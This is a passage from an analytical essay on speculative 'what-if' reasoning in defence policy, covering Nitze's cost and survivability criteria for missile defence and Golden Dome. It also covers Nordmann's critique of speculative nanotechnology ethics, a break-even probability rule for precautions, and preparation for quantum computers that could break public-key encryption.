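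### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned these worries into conditions. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 he said that a defence must be survivable, or it would be a tempting target for a first strike. It must also be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence must cost less than the enemy would spend on enough extra offence to overcome it. Otherwise the enemy would build more missiles.

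Suppose the attacker can add a warhead for $10 million, and the defender needs two interceptors at $4 million each to stop it. The defender spends only $8 million, so the shield passes on cost. Now suppose the attacker sends five decoys with each warhead, at $200,000 apiece, which raises the attacker's cost to $11 million. If the defender's sensors cannot tell the decoys from the warhead, the defender has to fire two interceptors at each of the six objects, which costs $48 million, and the shield fails. To pass again, the sensors would have to identify more than nine in ten decoys, even if the sensors were free. The physicists who studied directed energy found that ways of telling decoys from warheads were still at an early stage.

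The idea behind the cost test was older than SDI. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, led a study of every available way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study found that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at lower cost.

Nitze's criteria are a good example of a policy that does not assume the technology will arrive. Under them, the United States should move towards deploying a defence if, and only if, it can survive an attack and is cheaper to extend than to overcome. Someone who thought the shield impossible could accept this as readily as someone who expected it within ten years. If the research failed, the country would lose the money spent on it but keep its ability to retaliate.

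The tests were still difficult to apply. Nobody could calculate the cost ratio without knowing what both sides would build, and Washington and Moscow might well calculate it differently. The Soviets might also keep adding missiles even if this cost them more than it cost the Americans to counter them. The Office of Technology Assessment called the argument that a cheap enough defence would force the Soviets to cooperate "logically compelling", but saw no assurance that they would behave as Americans thought they should. Even with a favourable ratio, the shield might not be affordable, since the first interceptor would be useless without a very expensive system of sensors and computers.

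The criteria applied to deployment but not to research. OTA's analysts warned that a growing programme would create a constituency for moving from research to demonstrations and then to deployment, and they advised Congress to settle its criteria early. They described an especially unfortunate outcome in which the United States decided not to deploy the shield because research showed it would not work, but pursuing it had already led to the collapse of the ABM Treaty. The United States might then have to build more missiles to counter Soviet defences.

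Nitze hoped to fit the shield into a plan to cut nuclear weapons deeply, then move gradually to defences and eventually abolish nuclear arms. His colleagues were less sure that the parts of this plan were compatible. A week after the speech, Kenneth Dam, the Deputy Secretary of State, dictated a private note, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, saying that SDI and deep reductions were "both articles of faith with the President" and that the officials who had to reconcile them were unable to confront such basic questions.

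### Did the debate make the shield more believable?

Anyone who argues that a missile shield would tempt its owner to attack seems to concede that the shield might work. Years of argument about crisis stability could therefore have made the technology sound closer to being ready than it was. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann later made a similar complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology.

This is partly right, but critics of SDI could say without contradiction that the shield would fail and that it would be dangerous. A shield can be too weak to protect cities from a full attack and still strong enough to blunt a weakened retaliation, which is the Level 2 problem. To prevent misunderstanding, OTA's analysts also wrote that they "definitely do not predict" that anyone would propose or build the layered defence they had sketched to illustrate the engineering.

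Evidence that studies of this kind persuaded people that the shield was coming is hard to find. Supporters of the administration's defence plans did not treat OTA as an ally. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, Warner (1984) suggested that OTA's reviews of several Reagan proposals reflected political considerations and might have compromised national security. The physicists left strategy out of their report altogether, but its reception was still political. Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people almost inevitably interpret every action connected with such a report politically. A president's endorsement and a budget of billions probably did far more for the shield's credibility than any discussion of its consequences.

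### The effect on the Soviet Union

According to the Center for History and New Media, a university history project, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system. Yet the programme dominated strategic arms talks throughout the 1980s, and at home it drew people away from the movement for a nuclear freeze. Soviet leaders had to respond to the attempt to build Reagan's shield, even though it was never built.

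SDI's supporters credited it with an early success: bringing the Soviets back in 1985 to the arms talks they had walked out of in late 1983. That is possible, but the Soviets might have returned anyway. They had walked out in protest at new American missiles in Europe, and by 1985 the missiles were there and Reagan had been re-elected.

Some historians give the programme considerable credit. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Cold War* (2005), argues that it exploited the Soviet Union's backwardness in computing, where Soviet leaders knew they could not keep up. The Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* makes a narrower claim in its chapter *The Strategic Concept*, that Nitze's effort to connect Reagan's vision of a world without nuclear weapons to a practical transition from offence to defence "helped usher in" the arms control advances of 1985 to 1988.

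Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reached a much more sceptical conclusion from official Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). He found that SDI seriously concerned Soviet officials, but that it was not decisive in advancing arms control and complicated the negotiations. It also did not dissuade them from investing in ballistic missiles. They soon found ways to avoid a race in the same technologies and concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

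The course of the negotiations mostly supports Podvig. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed enormous cuts in their arsenals, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed a treaty that December. Someone who agrees with Gaddis can reply that Gorbachev offered such large cuts because he feared SDI. Podvig's documents are evidence against that reply, but they cannot rule it out, because a leader's private reasons are not always recorded.

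OTA's analysts had expected Moscow to respond at first with countermeasures and more offensive weapons. Podvig's description of the Soviet reaction fits the prediction about countermeasures well. It does not test their account of Level 2, because neither country ever had a Level 2 shield.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national shield, now called Golden Dome, meant to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. The shield's most ambitious part, a constellation of interceptors in orbit, does not yet exist, according to *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles,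 2026).

In the newest independent technical assessment, *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (October 2026), the physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego see no prospect of a successful defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They are more definite than the physicists of 1987, who thought there was too little information to decide. They note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades, and that no system has shown it can intercept even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

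They also doubt that defenses could stop smaller attacks. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each, along with sophisticated countermeasures. The ground-based system has 44 interceptors. Even if each missile carried only two warheads, assigning one interceptor to each warhead would leave only four for decoys or misses.

The cost is in dispute too. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports that Pentagon officials told Congress in April 2026 that the system would cost $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion in May and said the system still could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, replied that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building". Much of the design is secret, so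 outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is right.

The orbiting interceptors account for about $840 billion, or 70%, of the budget office's figure. Trump's order calls for their "development and deployment". Under Nitze's criteria, deployment would have had to wait until someone showed that the interceptors could survive an attack, and that adding more of them would cost the United States less than overcoming them would cost Russia or China.

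## Molecular nanotechnology and the charge of speculative ethics

The physicists who studied missile defence in 1987 could measure a laser and calculate how far short it fell, but molecular manufacturing offered nothing comparable to measure. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things, including more assemblers, by placing other molecules in precise positions. With enough assemblers, a small factory could turn cheap raw materials into computers, medicines or missiles.

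Nobody has built the molecular assembler that Drexler described. Most of what scientists call nanotechnology is more ordinary, such as new coatings, fine particles and smaller transistors. Drexler's idea still prompted a small literature on its military consequences, and the wider excitement about nanotechnology provoked a philosophical criticism of what-if reasoning that applies well beyond that field.

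### War with assemblers

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper, Mark Gubrud argued that Pentagon planners were underestimating how much new technology could change warfare. He expected self-replicating factories to upset the nuclear stalemate, because each side would feel pressed to start arming before the other. He expected the same of any arms industry that ran entirely on artificial general intelligence, a term few people had used before him.

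An example with invented numbers shows why copying matters. Suppose a factory can build a copy of itself in a week, and each copy can do the same. A country that starts ten weeks before its rival will have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many factories for as long as both keep doubling, whereas in ordinary arms production a ten-week lead makes little difference. Once the leader runs short of energy or raw materials, its rival starts to catch up. The danger therefore depends on how long the doubling lasts, and nobody could estimate that without a working assembler.

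Other writers started from the same antecedent but gave a different reason why it could lead to war. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Mike Treder argued that countries able to make everything at home would have less reason to stay on good terms with their trading partners. That is plausible, but they would also have less reason to seize a neighbour's mines or shipping lanes. Even if assemblers worked perfectly, then, self-sufficiency might or might not make war more likely.

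Several authors moved quickly to policy. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, called for an "Inner Space Treaty" and wanted arms controllers to take up the subject soon. According to Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also wanted governments to start planning. He saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. His claim was a forecast rather than a conditional. The ten years ended in 2013, and the three decades end in 2033.

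The physicist Jürgen Altmann was more cautious. His *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) compared the military research programmes already under way in the United States and other countries, then surveyed possible applications and countermeasures. It then turned to preventive arms control, which limits weapons before anyone deploys them. Because the programmes existed, much of the study could be useful even if nobody ever built an assembler.

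### Physical and technical possibility

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could never work as Drexler described them. Mechanical fingers that placed single atoms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. He also pointed out that living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins to order.

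In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) distinguished physical possibility, which covers everything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which covers only what humans can build. He complained that many promises about nanotechnology rest on the assumption that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible. The ribosome proves that nature permits a molecular machine that works in water with a limited set of ingredients, but not that engineers can build one that produces hard materials at factory speed. Similarly, nobody doubted in 1949 that fusion could release energy, since the sun runs on it, but that knowledge did not give the General Advisory Committee a way to ignite the fuel in a hydrogen bomb.

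According to *Against nanoethics*, a blog post by the physicist Richard Jones, Altmann wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and Nordmann took up the request. A committee of the US National Research Council examined the subject in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, accuracy or efficiency of such systems. The committee neither established nor ruled out the possibility of molecular manufacturing, much as the physicists of 1987 had neither established nor ruled out directed-energy weapons.

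### The foreshortened conditional

Alfred Nordmann is a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In 2007 he mainly criticized the ethics of human enhancement, though his examples included molecular manufacturing and intelligent machines. He identified a pattern he called "if and then". The writer begins a sentence by suggesting a possible technology, ends it with a consequence that needs attention now, and by then is treating the possibility as inevitable. Nordmann described this as foreshortening the conditional.

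His clearest example is about life extension. He accepts that if we could conquer ageing and become immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This turns a question for people who have a working treatment into an accusation against people who have none, and implies that they must support the research however remote its chances.

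Nordmann wrote the foreshortened version himself. The closest remark he quotes is by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who said he saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. De Grey could hold this view without calling sceptics murderers.

The military literature offers a better example. In a paper carried by Nanotechnology Now, the naval officer Thomas Vandermolen wrote that molecular nanotechnology's arrival "will cause an avalanche of problems and threats", and that a control strategy "must therefore be ready before that day arrives". He acknowledged that the timeline was uncertain, but gave no sign of doubting that the technology would arrive.

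Vandermolen's argument is easy to repair. If molecular manufacturing arrives, it will probably cause serious trouble, and a treaty takes years to negotiate, so it may be worth starting talks before anyone knows whether the technology will work. This version could well be sound, but unlike the original, it requires some idea of how likely the technology is and how much money and effort the talks would take.

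Nordmann contrasts such arguments with the claim that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People who heard this asked whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than debating the ethics of life under water. Someone who foreshortens a conditional skips these questions about the past and present, though the answers determine whether the antecedent will come true.

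The contrast is somewhat oversimplified, because the Dutch also prepare for the consequent when they plan for higher seas. But they can plan from measured trends and well-understood physics, while for assemblers there was no trend to measure.

Even where there is a trend, people can read too much into it. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and according to the draft, a similar rate of progress might bring them close to natural speech by 2020. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, so speech at 150 five-letter words a minute would need about 6,000 bits a minute. Two measurements are too few to show how the speed will grow. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would reach 6,000 bits a minute around 2013, but if it kept rising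 by 9.5 bits a minute each year, they would need more than 600 years.

Two American teams reported in *Nature* in 2023 that brain implants had turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The workshop was too optimistic, but it came much closer than Nordmann's scepticism suggested it would. He had denied that any existing trend led from controlling a device to communicating thoughts. He could still defend that claim, because the implants pick up signals for moving the mouth and tongue, but the distinction may matter little to a patient who can talk again.

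### Can anyone judge a transformed world?

Nordmann also argued that questions about radically enhanced people are unintelligible. We can imagine playing the piano better because we know what practice does, but we cannot imagine being a different kind of being. He doubted that anyone could even say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He suggested that people who think they can answer such questions have started treating a human being as a machine with adjustable settings for strength, memory and lifespan.

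Nordmann later extended the argument from enhanced people to future societies. *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* separates two senses of "the future". In the trivial sense, it is a later moment in the world we know. Firefighters who train for an airliner hitting a nuclear power plant are preparing for that kind of future, since versions of the accident have happened before. In the non-trivial sense, it is a different era that new technology has brought about, in which people have new values. Nordmann thinks that nobody can anticipate that era and that judging its technologies by our values is paternalistic.

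If this view covers every consequence of a technical breakthrough, the hydrogen bomb is a problem for it. The 1949 committee correctly anticipated the damage the bomb would do, although nobody yet knew how to make one. Nordmann could answer that Hiroshima had already shown what a nuclear explosion does to a city, so the hydrogen bomb was an extreme case of something familiar. That answer is fair, but the same reasoning would also justify much of what military analysts want to study. Governments have long experience of arms races, surprise attacks and the fear of falling behind, so Gubrud's claims about rivals rushing to arm are intelligible whatever one thinks of assemblers. His subject becomes harder to grasp only when the analyst asks how a society with unlimited goods would think about war, or whether it would still have states.

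### Thought experiments and foresight

Nordmann objects to writers who present a far-fetched story as foresight and ask the public to prepare for it. He does not object to far-fetched ideas themselves. Philosophers have long imagined evil demons and brains in vats, and he thinks they learn from these stories because they do not have to believe them. A story about immortality can likewise help people work out what they want from their lives.

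The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists had to avoid speculative scenarios, science would lose ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. Nordmann answered that she had misclassified thought experiments, since people who use them know that their premises are only suppositions. He seems to be right on this point, and they disagree less than it first appears. Diane Michelfelder argued in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) that speculation, even when it is not treated as foresight, can bring out values that people would otherwise overlook, reframe issues and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

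### The break-even probability

Another of Roache's arguments bears more directly on defence policy. She thought that the focus on speculation was a distraction and that people should try to bring about what is most valuable. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. Other philosophers had proposed taking precautions only against "credible" threats, but she objected that this could exclude dangers that deserve attention.

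Her point can be turned into a rule. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the technology arrives. If the technology arrives and nobody has prepared, the loss is L, and the precaution averts a share r of that loss. With a probability p of arrival, the precaution saves p × r × L on average, so it pays when

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a government could spend $50 million on watching foreign research and drafting a treaty against self-replicating weapons. It expects an unprepared world to lose $1 trillion if such weapons arrive, and thinks the early work would avert 5% of this, or $50 billion. The break-even probability is $50 million / $50 billion, or 0.1%. A crash programme of defences might avert 40% of the loss, or $400 billion, but cost $100 billion, so its break-even probability is 25%. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 2% should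 support the early work and oppose the crash programme.

C has to include the precaution's side effects as well as its price. A crash programme might frighten a rival into starting one of its own, which would raise the probability that the calculation treats as fixed.

The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but a government could wait. Nordmann mentions patience as a strategy for ethicists, who can take up an issue once it arises. Suppose that, if the weapons are coming, there is a 90% chance of enough warning to do the same work later with the same effect. Starting early then helps only in the other 10% of cases, and the break-even probability for the treaty work rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Waiting is less attractive when the harm begins before the technology exists, as it does if an enemy is already copying encrypted secrets to decrypt with a future quantum computer.

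### When nobody can defend a probability

Critics can fairly object that the 2% is not based on evidence. For assemblers, Phoenix's "very little doubt" and Smalley's outright denial imply probabilities close to 1 and close to 0. Brey (2012), a philosopher of technology, explains why the problem is worst early in a technology's development. While scientists are still working on basic principles, they may know nothing about the devices that could result, so ethical reflection on the consequences may be "wholly speculative".

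The rule can still help without an exact probability, because the analyst only needs a reason to think it is above or below the break-even point. If informed people defend figures between 0.01% and 5%, all of them should reject the crash programme, which has a threshold of 25%. They will disagree about the treaty work, because its threshold of 0.1% falls inside their range. A sensible response is to look for steps that would be worth their cost even without assemblers, or to pay for better evidence about the antecedent. A technical review costs very little compared with either programme, which is a good argument for the academy report that Altmann wanted.

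Some readers may want to treat ignorance as a 50% chance, and Nordmann accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom of doing much the same. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. But he didn't say that the two outcomes were equally likely, and a possibility can be worth considering at 5%. By 2026 some philosophers thought that human-level AI had already arrived, so a rule against discussing "incredible" futures in 2007 would have excluded one that many people now take seriously. That doesn't make the other items on Nordmann's list, including molecular manufacturing, any more likely.

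The rule has a more serious weakness when the loss has no limit. If L rises from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability of the treaty work falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The decision then depends on whether the chance of assemblers is one in a million or one in a hundred million, and nobody can tell which it is. If L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any finite cost. Similarly, in the foreshortened argument about immortality, it makes no difference how unlikely the research is to succeed once enough lives are at stake.

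Someone could also argue that the treaty work risks an unlimited loss, because it might lead a hostile government to take assemblers seriously and destroy the world with them. The rule would then support both doing the work and avoiding it. Analysts can avoid this by limiting L to losses they can describe and requiring positive evidence that the antecedent is possible, beyond the lack of a disproof. They should also check whether the advice changes when L is ten times smaller. These checks won't settle every case, because some losses, such as a nuclear war, are enormous, and even a small probability of one can justify a great deal of effort.

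### The argument from scarce attention

Nordmann wrote that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and he returned to the theme two years later in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). Three researchers in Toronto had warned in 2003 that ethics was lagging behind the science of nanotechnology. By 2009, Nordmann and Rip could point to a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but they complained that most of this work was too futuristic. Philosophers were discussing the privacy of thoughts that no machine could read and mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. Remote monitoring also got little attention, though it was likely to change how doctors and hospitals dealt with patients.

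Editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that disruptive scenarios are worth considering even if they are remote, because it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, replied that this argument leaves out the opportunity cost, meaning whatever else people could have done with the same time and money.

The break-even rule also leaves out what the money could achieve elsewhere, unless C includes it. If the probability of assemblers is 2%, the $50 million of treaty work averts an average of $1 billion in losses, or $20 for each dollar spent. Suppose the same money would avert $1.5 billion of certain harm from nanoparticles already on sale, or $30 for each dollar. A government that can afford only one should spend the money on the nanoparticles, even though 2% is twenty times the break-even probability. The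 treaty work would be the better choice only if the probability of assemblers were above 3%.

The argument from scarcity is sound, but its force depends on facts that Nordmann and Rip did not supply. They didn't say how many of those papers were speculative, and it's unclear how much of the attention could have shifted to topics like deep-brain stimulation. A defence analyst who gives up on assemblers may turn to submarines instead, and a striking scenario may draw new people and money to the subject.

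Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of it, since philosophers who discuss a technology make it sound more credible. They proposed examining the quality of promises. For example, they suggested that ethicists ask whether new tests would diagnose anything before worrying about patients who learn of diseases nobody can treat. More data are of little use if doctors cannot link them to a disease.

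### Exploration instead of advice

The German philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge their claims rest on and do not present the result as applied ethics. He calls this alternative explorative philosophy. It draws on epistemology (what can we know about the future?), hermeneutics (what do people mean by their visions of it, and what can we learn from them about the present?) and anthropology (how do these visions change our idea of a human being?).

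On this approach, a scholar could study Drexler's assemblers to learn what people in the 1990s feared about losing the nuclear stalemate, without advising anyone to negotiate a treaty. This works well for philosophers but is harder for a defence ministry, which has to decide whether to spend the $50 million. If it postpones the decision, it is in effect choosing not to spend the money for now. Grunwald's first condition is still useful to officials, because they can see which numbers to doubt when a study separates measured facts from guesses.

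Nordmann's later work rejects the idea that responsible policy requires knowledge of a non-trivial future. He notes that policymakers watching for energy breakthroughs failed to foresee fracking, though the idea was old. He would rather have institutions that adapt quickly, and he recommends treating scenarios as proposals for a different world that people can accept or reject. David Guston, a leading advocate of anticipatory governance, worried that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices.

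In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, Urueña (2022) gives the most detailed answer to Nordmann, arguing that he defines anticipation too narrowly. Urueña distinguishes four uses for pictures of the future: predicting it, planning towards or away from a target, exploring several alternatives, and examining the assumptions behind the pictures. He agrees that anticipation can cause the problems Nordmann describes when people treat it as knowledge of what may come. But he argues that scholars of responsible innovation mostly reject prediction, and that Nordmann's criticisms are a reason to do more anticipation of the fourth kind. Military studies tend to mix these uses, so a scenario may begin as an exploration and end up in a budget request as a prediction.

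### Which charges apply to every study

Careful authors can avoid foreshortening, or dropping the "if" from a conditional claim. The analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment kept the "if", as Nitze did in his conditions for deployment, but Vandermolen dropped it. The charge of passing off thought experiments as foresight also applies only to authors who do so, although even a careful author cannot stop a minister or a newspaper from quoting the conclusion without the condition. Putting an estimate of how likely the condition is next to the conclusion makes this harder to do by accident.

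The strength of the charge of unintelligibility depends more on the subject than on how careful the author is. The charge has little force against an estimate of blast damage or warheads intercepted, and somewhat more against a claim about how people would live, or what they would fight over, after a technology had changed nearly everything.

Every what-if study uses attention, so the argument from scarcity applies to all of them, but the amounts differ greatly. The General Advisory Committee spent two days on the hydrogen bomb, while the Strategic Defense Initiative cost tens of billions of dollars. Thinking about a technology usually takes far fewer resources than preparing for it, so a critic who objects to the use of resources should look first at the policy step.

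Whether a study distracts its readers from present technology is an empirical question. Critics also think military talk about AGI hides ordinary problems. Altmann's survey is less open to the charge of distraction than most because it began with weapons research that governments were already funding.

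## Preparing for a quantum computer that breaks codes

Physicists can specify in detail the quantum computer that would break most of the public-key encryption now in use, whereas nobody could say how far engineers were from a molecular assembler. No such computer exists, and some researchers think none ever will. The United States is replacing the encryption anyway in its civilian agencies and armed forces.

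### How the machine would break a key

Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that an enemy is tapping. In RSA, one of the most common schemes, the recipient publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. If N is 2,048 bits long (about 617 digits), nobody knows a way for an ordinary computer to find the primes in a reasonable time.

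In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, then the same four again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. For a 2,048-bit number the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and it can process the powers together and make the wrong answers cancel out.

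This threatened all three main public-key schemes of the time, including those based on elliptic curves (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*). It does not threaten the ciphers that encrypt the message itself once both sides have a key.

The obstacle to building a quantum computer that breaks codes is noise, which causes errors. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes billions of error-free operations, but a machine that cannot correct its errors can perform only thousands. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the requirement at one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, which would take hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits to build.

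Estimates of how many qubits a quantum computer would need to break 2048-bit RSA encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cut that by a factor of 20, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) and Pappalardo and colleagues gave much lower estimates.

| Estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
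|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, one error per 1,000 operations |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | about 100,000 | nearly a month | Each qubit connects to ten others |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits that flip between 0 and 1 about once a century |

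The first two rows assume the same hardware, so the drop between them came entirely from better methods. The last two assume more demanding hardware. Google's researchers caution in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a small machine with such demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger one with easier ones. Pappalardo and most of his colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits. They acknowledge that nobody has measured a qubit lasting anywhere near that long without flipping. They estimate that the machine would need 45,000 qubits if the qubits flipped about once an hour.

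### Whether anyone can build it

All these estimates rely on the threshold theorem, which shows that error correction can keep a quantum computation of any length reliable if errors are rare enough, local and only weakly correlated. The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that the last condition holds in nature. In Kalai (2026), *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, he restates his long-held view that quantum computers better than ordinary ones are inherently impossible, and revisits a conjecture he made in 2006. The conjecture is that whenever two physical qubits are entangled (linked so that neither can be fully described on its own), some errors will affect both at once, regardless of how they became entangled.

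In Kalai's example, an operation that links two qubits directly has a 0.5% chance of scrambling both. If engineers link them through a third qubit instead, then under a simple standard model both are scrambled only when two separate faults coincide, a probability of 0.005² = 0.0025%. Kalai expects the probability to stay close to 0.5%, about 200 times as high. Existing devices could test this, although isolating the right kind of error is difficult. He says the conjecture is still open and that he never regarded it as a reason for others to change their minds about quantum computers.

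*Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Adversarial Errors* (2026) offers a mathematical reply, a scheme that works even if an adversary chooses the errors. But it assumes that the ordinary computers assisting the quantum one make no mistakes, and no scheme can survive unlimited errors. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) raises a different doubt, that thermodynamics may impose a limit even if quantum mechanics holds at every scale. Only experiments can settle whether real machines meet the threshold theorem's conditions. In one encouraging result, a logical qubit on Google's Willow processor survived more than twice as long as the best physical qubit, as the theorem predicts. But storing one logical qubit is much easier than computing with a thousand.

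Most specialists expect a code-breaking quantum computer eventually. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 of them and found an average probability of 28–49% that such a machine would exist within 10 years, and 51–70% within 15. Each range runs from a pessimistic to an optimistic reading of the same answers, because respondents picked broad bands rather than exact figures. A year earlier, the 10-year range was 19–34% (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*).

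These are the best figures available for the antecedent, but they are not very good. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, points out that the panel had shrunk from 37 people in 2023, that nobody on it was based in China, and that the average could move noticeably if two or three people chose a different band. Mosca also runs a company that specialises in protection against quantum computers, and Ivezic sells advice on the subject.

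### Harm before the machine exists

An enemy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. A message sent in 2026 may therefore already be compromised if its contents still matter when the computer is built, whereas a hydrogen bomb can do no harm before it exists. The computer's owner would also have strong reason to keep it secret. Fermi and Rabi could count on detecting a Soviet bomb test from abroad, but decrypting old messages produces no fallout to detect. Most of the experts who answered a question about covert research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

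Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets should switch to new encryption even sooner than others. His rule for deciding when to worry is

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the secret must last, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists.

Suppose a navy transmits data on how much noise its new submarines make, and the data must stay secret for 25 years. If the navy starts replacing its encryption at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2031, then x + y = 25 + 5 = 30. If the machine arrives in 15 years, at the end of 2041, the navy has a serious problem. Data sent just before the switch should stay secret until 2056, but the enemy could read it 15 years early. Data sent at the end of 2026 would be exposed 10 years early.

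Even if the navy switched overnight, x + y would be 25, which is still more than 15. New messages would be safe, but the enemy could still read any messages it had recorded since the end of 2016 before their 25 years of secrecy were up. The navy cannot recall those messages, and each year it delays the switch gives the enemy another year's worth. An order to move a ship tomorrow is much less of a problem, because it will be worthless long before 2041.

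The inequality treats z as a known number. A more careful version uses the probability that the machine will arrive within x + y years. If a secret must last five years and the switch takes five more, that probability is 28–49%, according to the survey.

It also leaves out how much the enemy could decrypt. At 3.14 days per key, the kind of machine Pappalardo and colleagues describe could break about 116 RSA keys a year. They estimate that a common elliptic-curve key would take roughly an hour, which allows some 8,500 a year. An enemy with millions of recorded conversations, each with its own key, would have to choose which ones to decrypt. This limit protects routine traffic better than submarine data, which the enemy would probably decrypt first.

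### The deadlines

President Biden's memorandum of May 2022 set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. That September the National Security Agency, which sets the rules for military and intelligence systems, told the owners of those systems to prepare and budget for new algorithms. The NSA treated a code-breaking quantum computer as a possibility, saying the algorithms would protect these systems "in the event" that one became "an achievable reality".

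The replacements were not ready until August 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the first standards for them. The algorithm ML-KEM sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update. Both rely on mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

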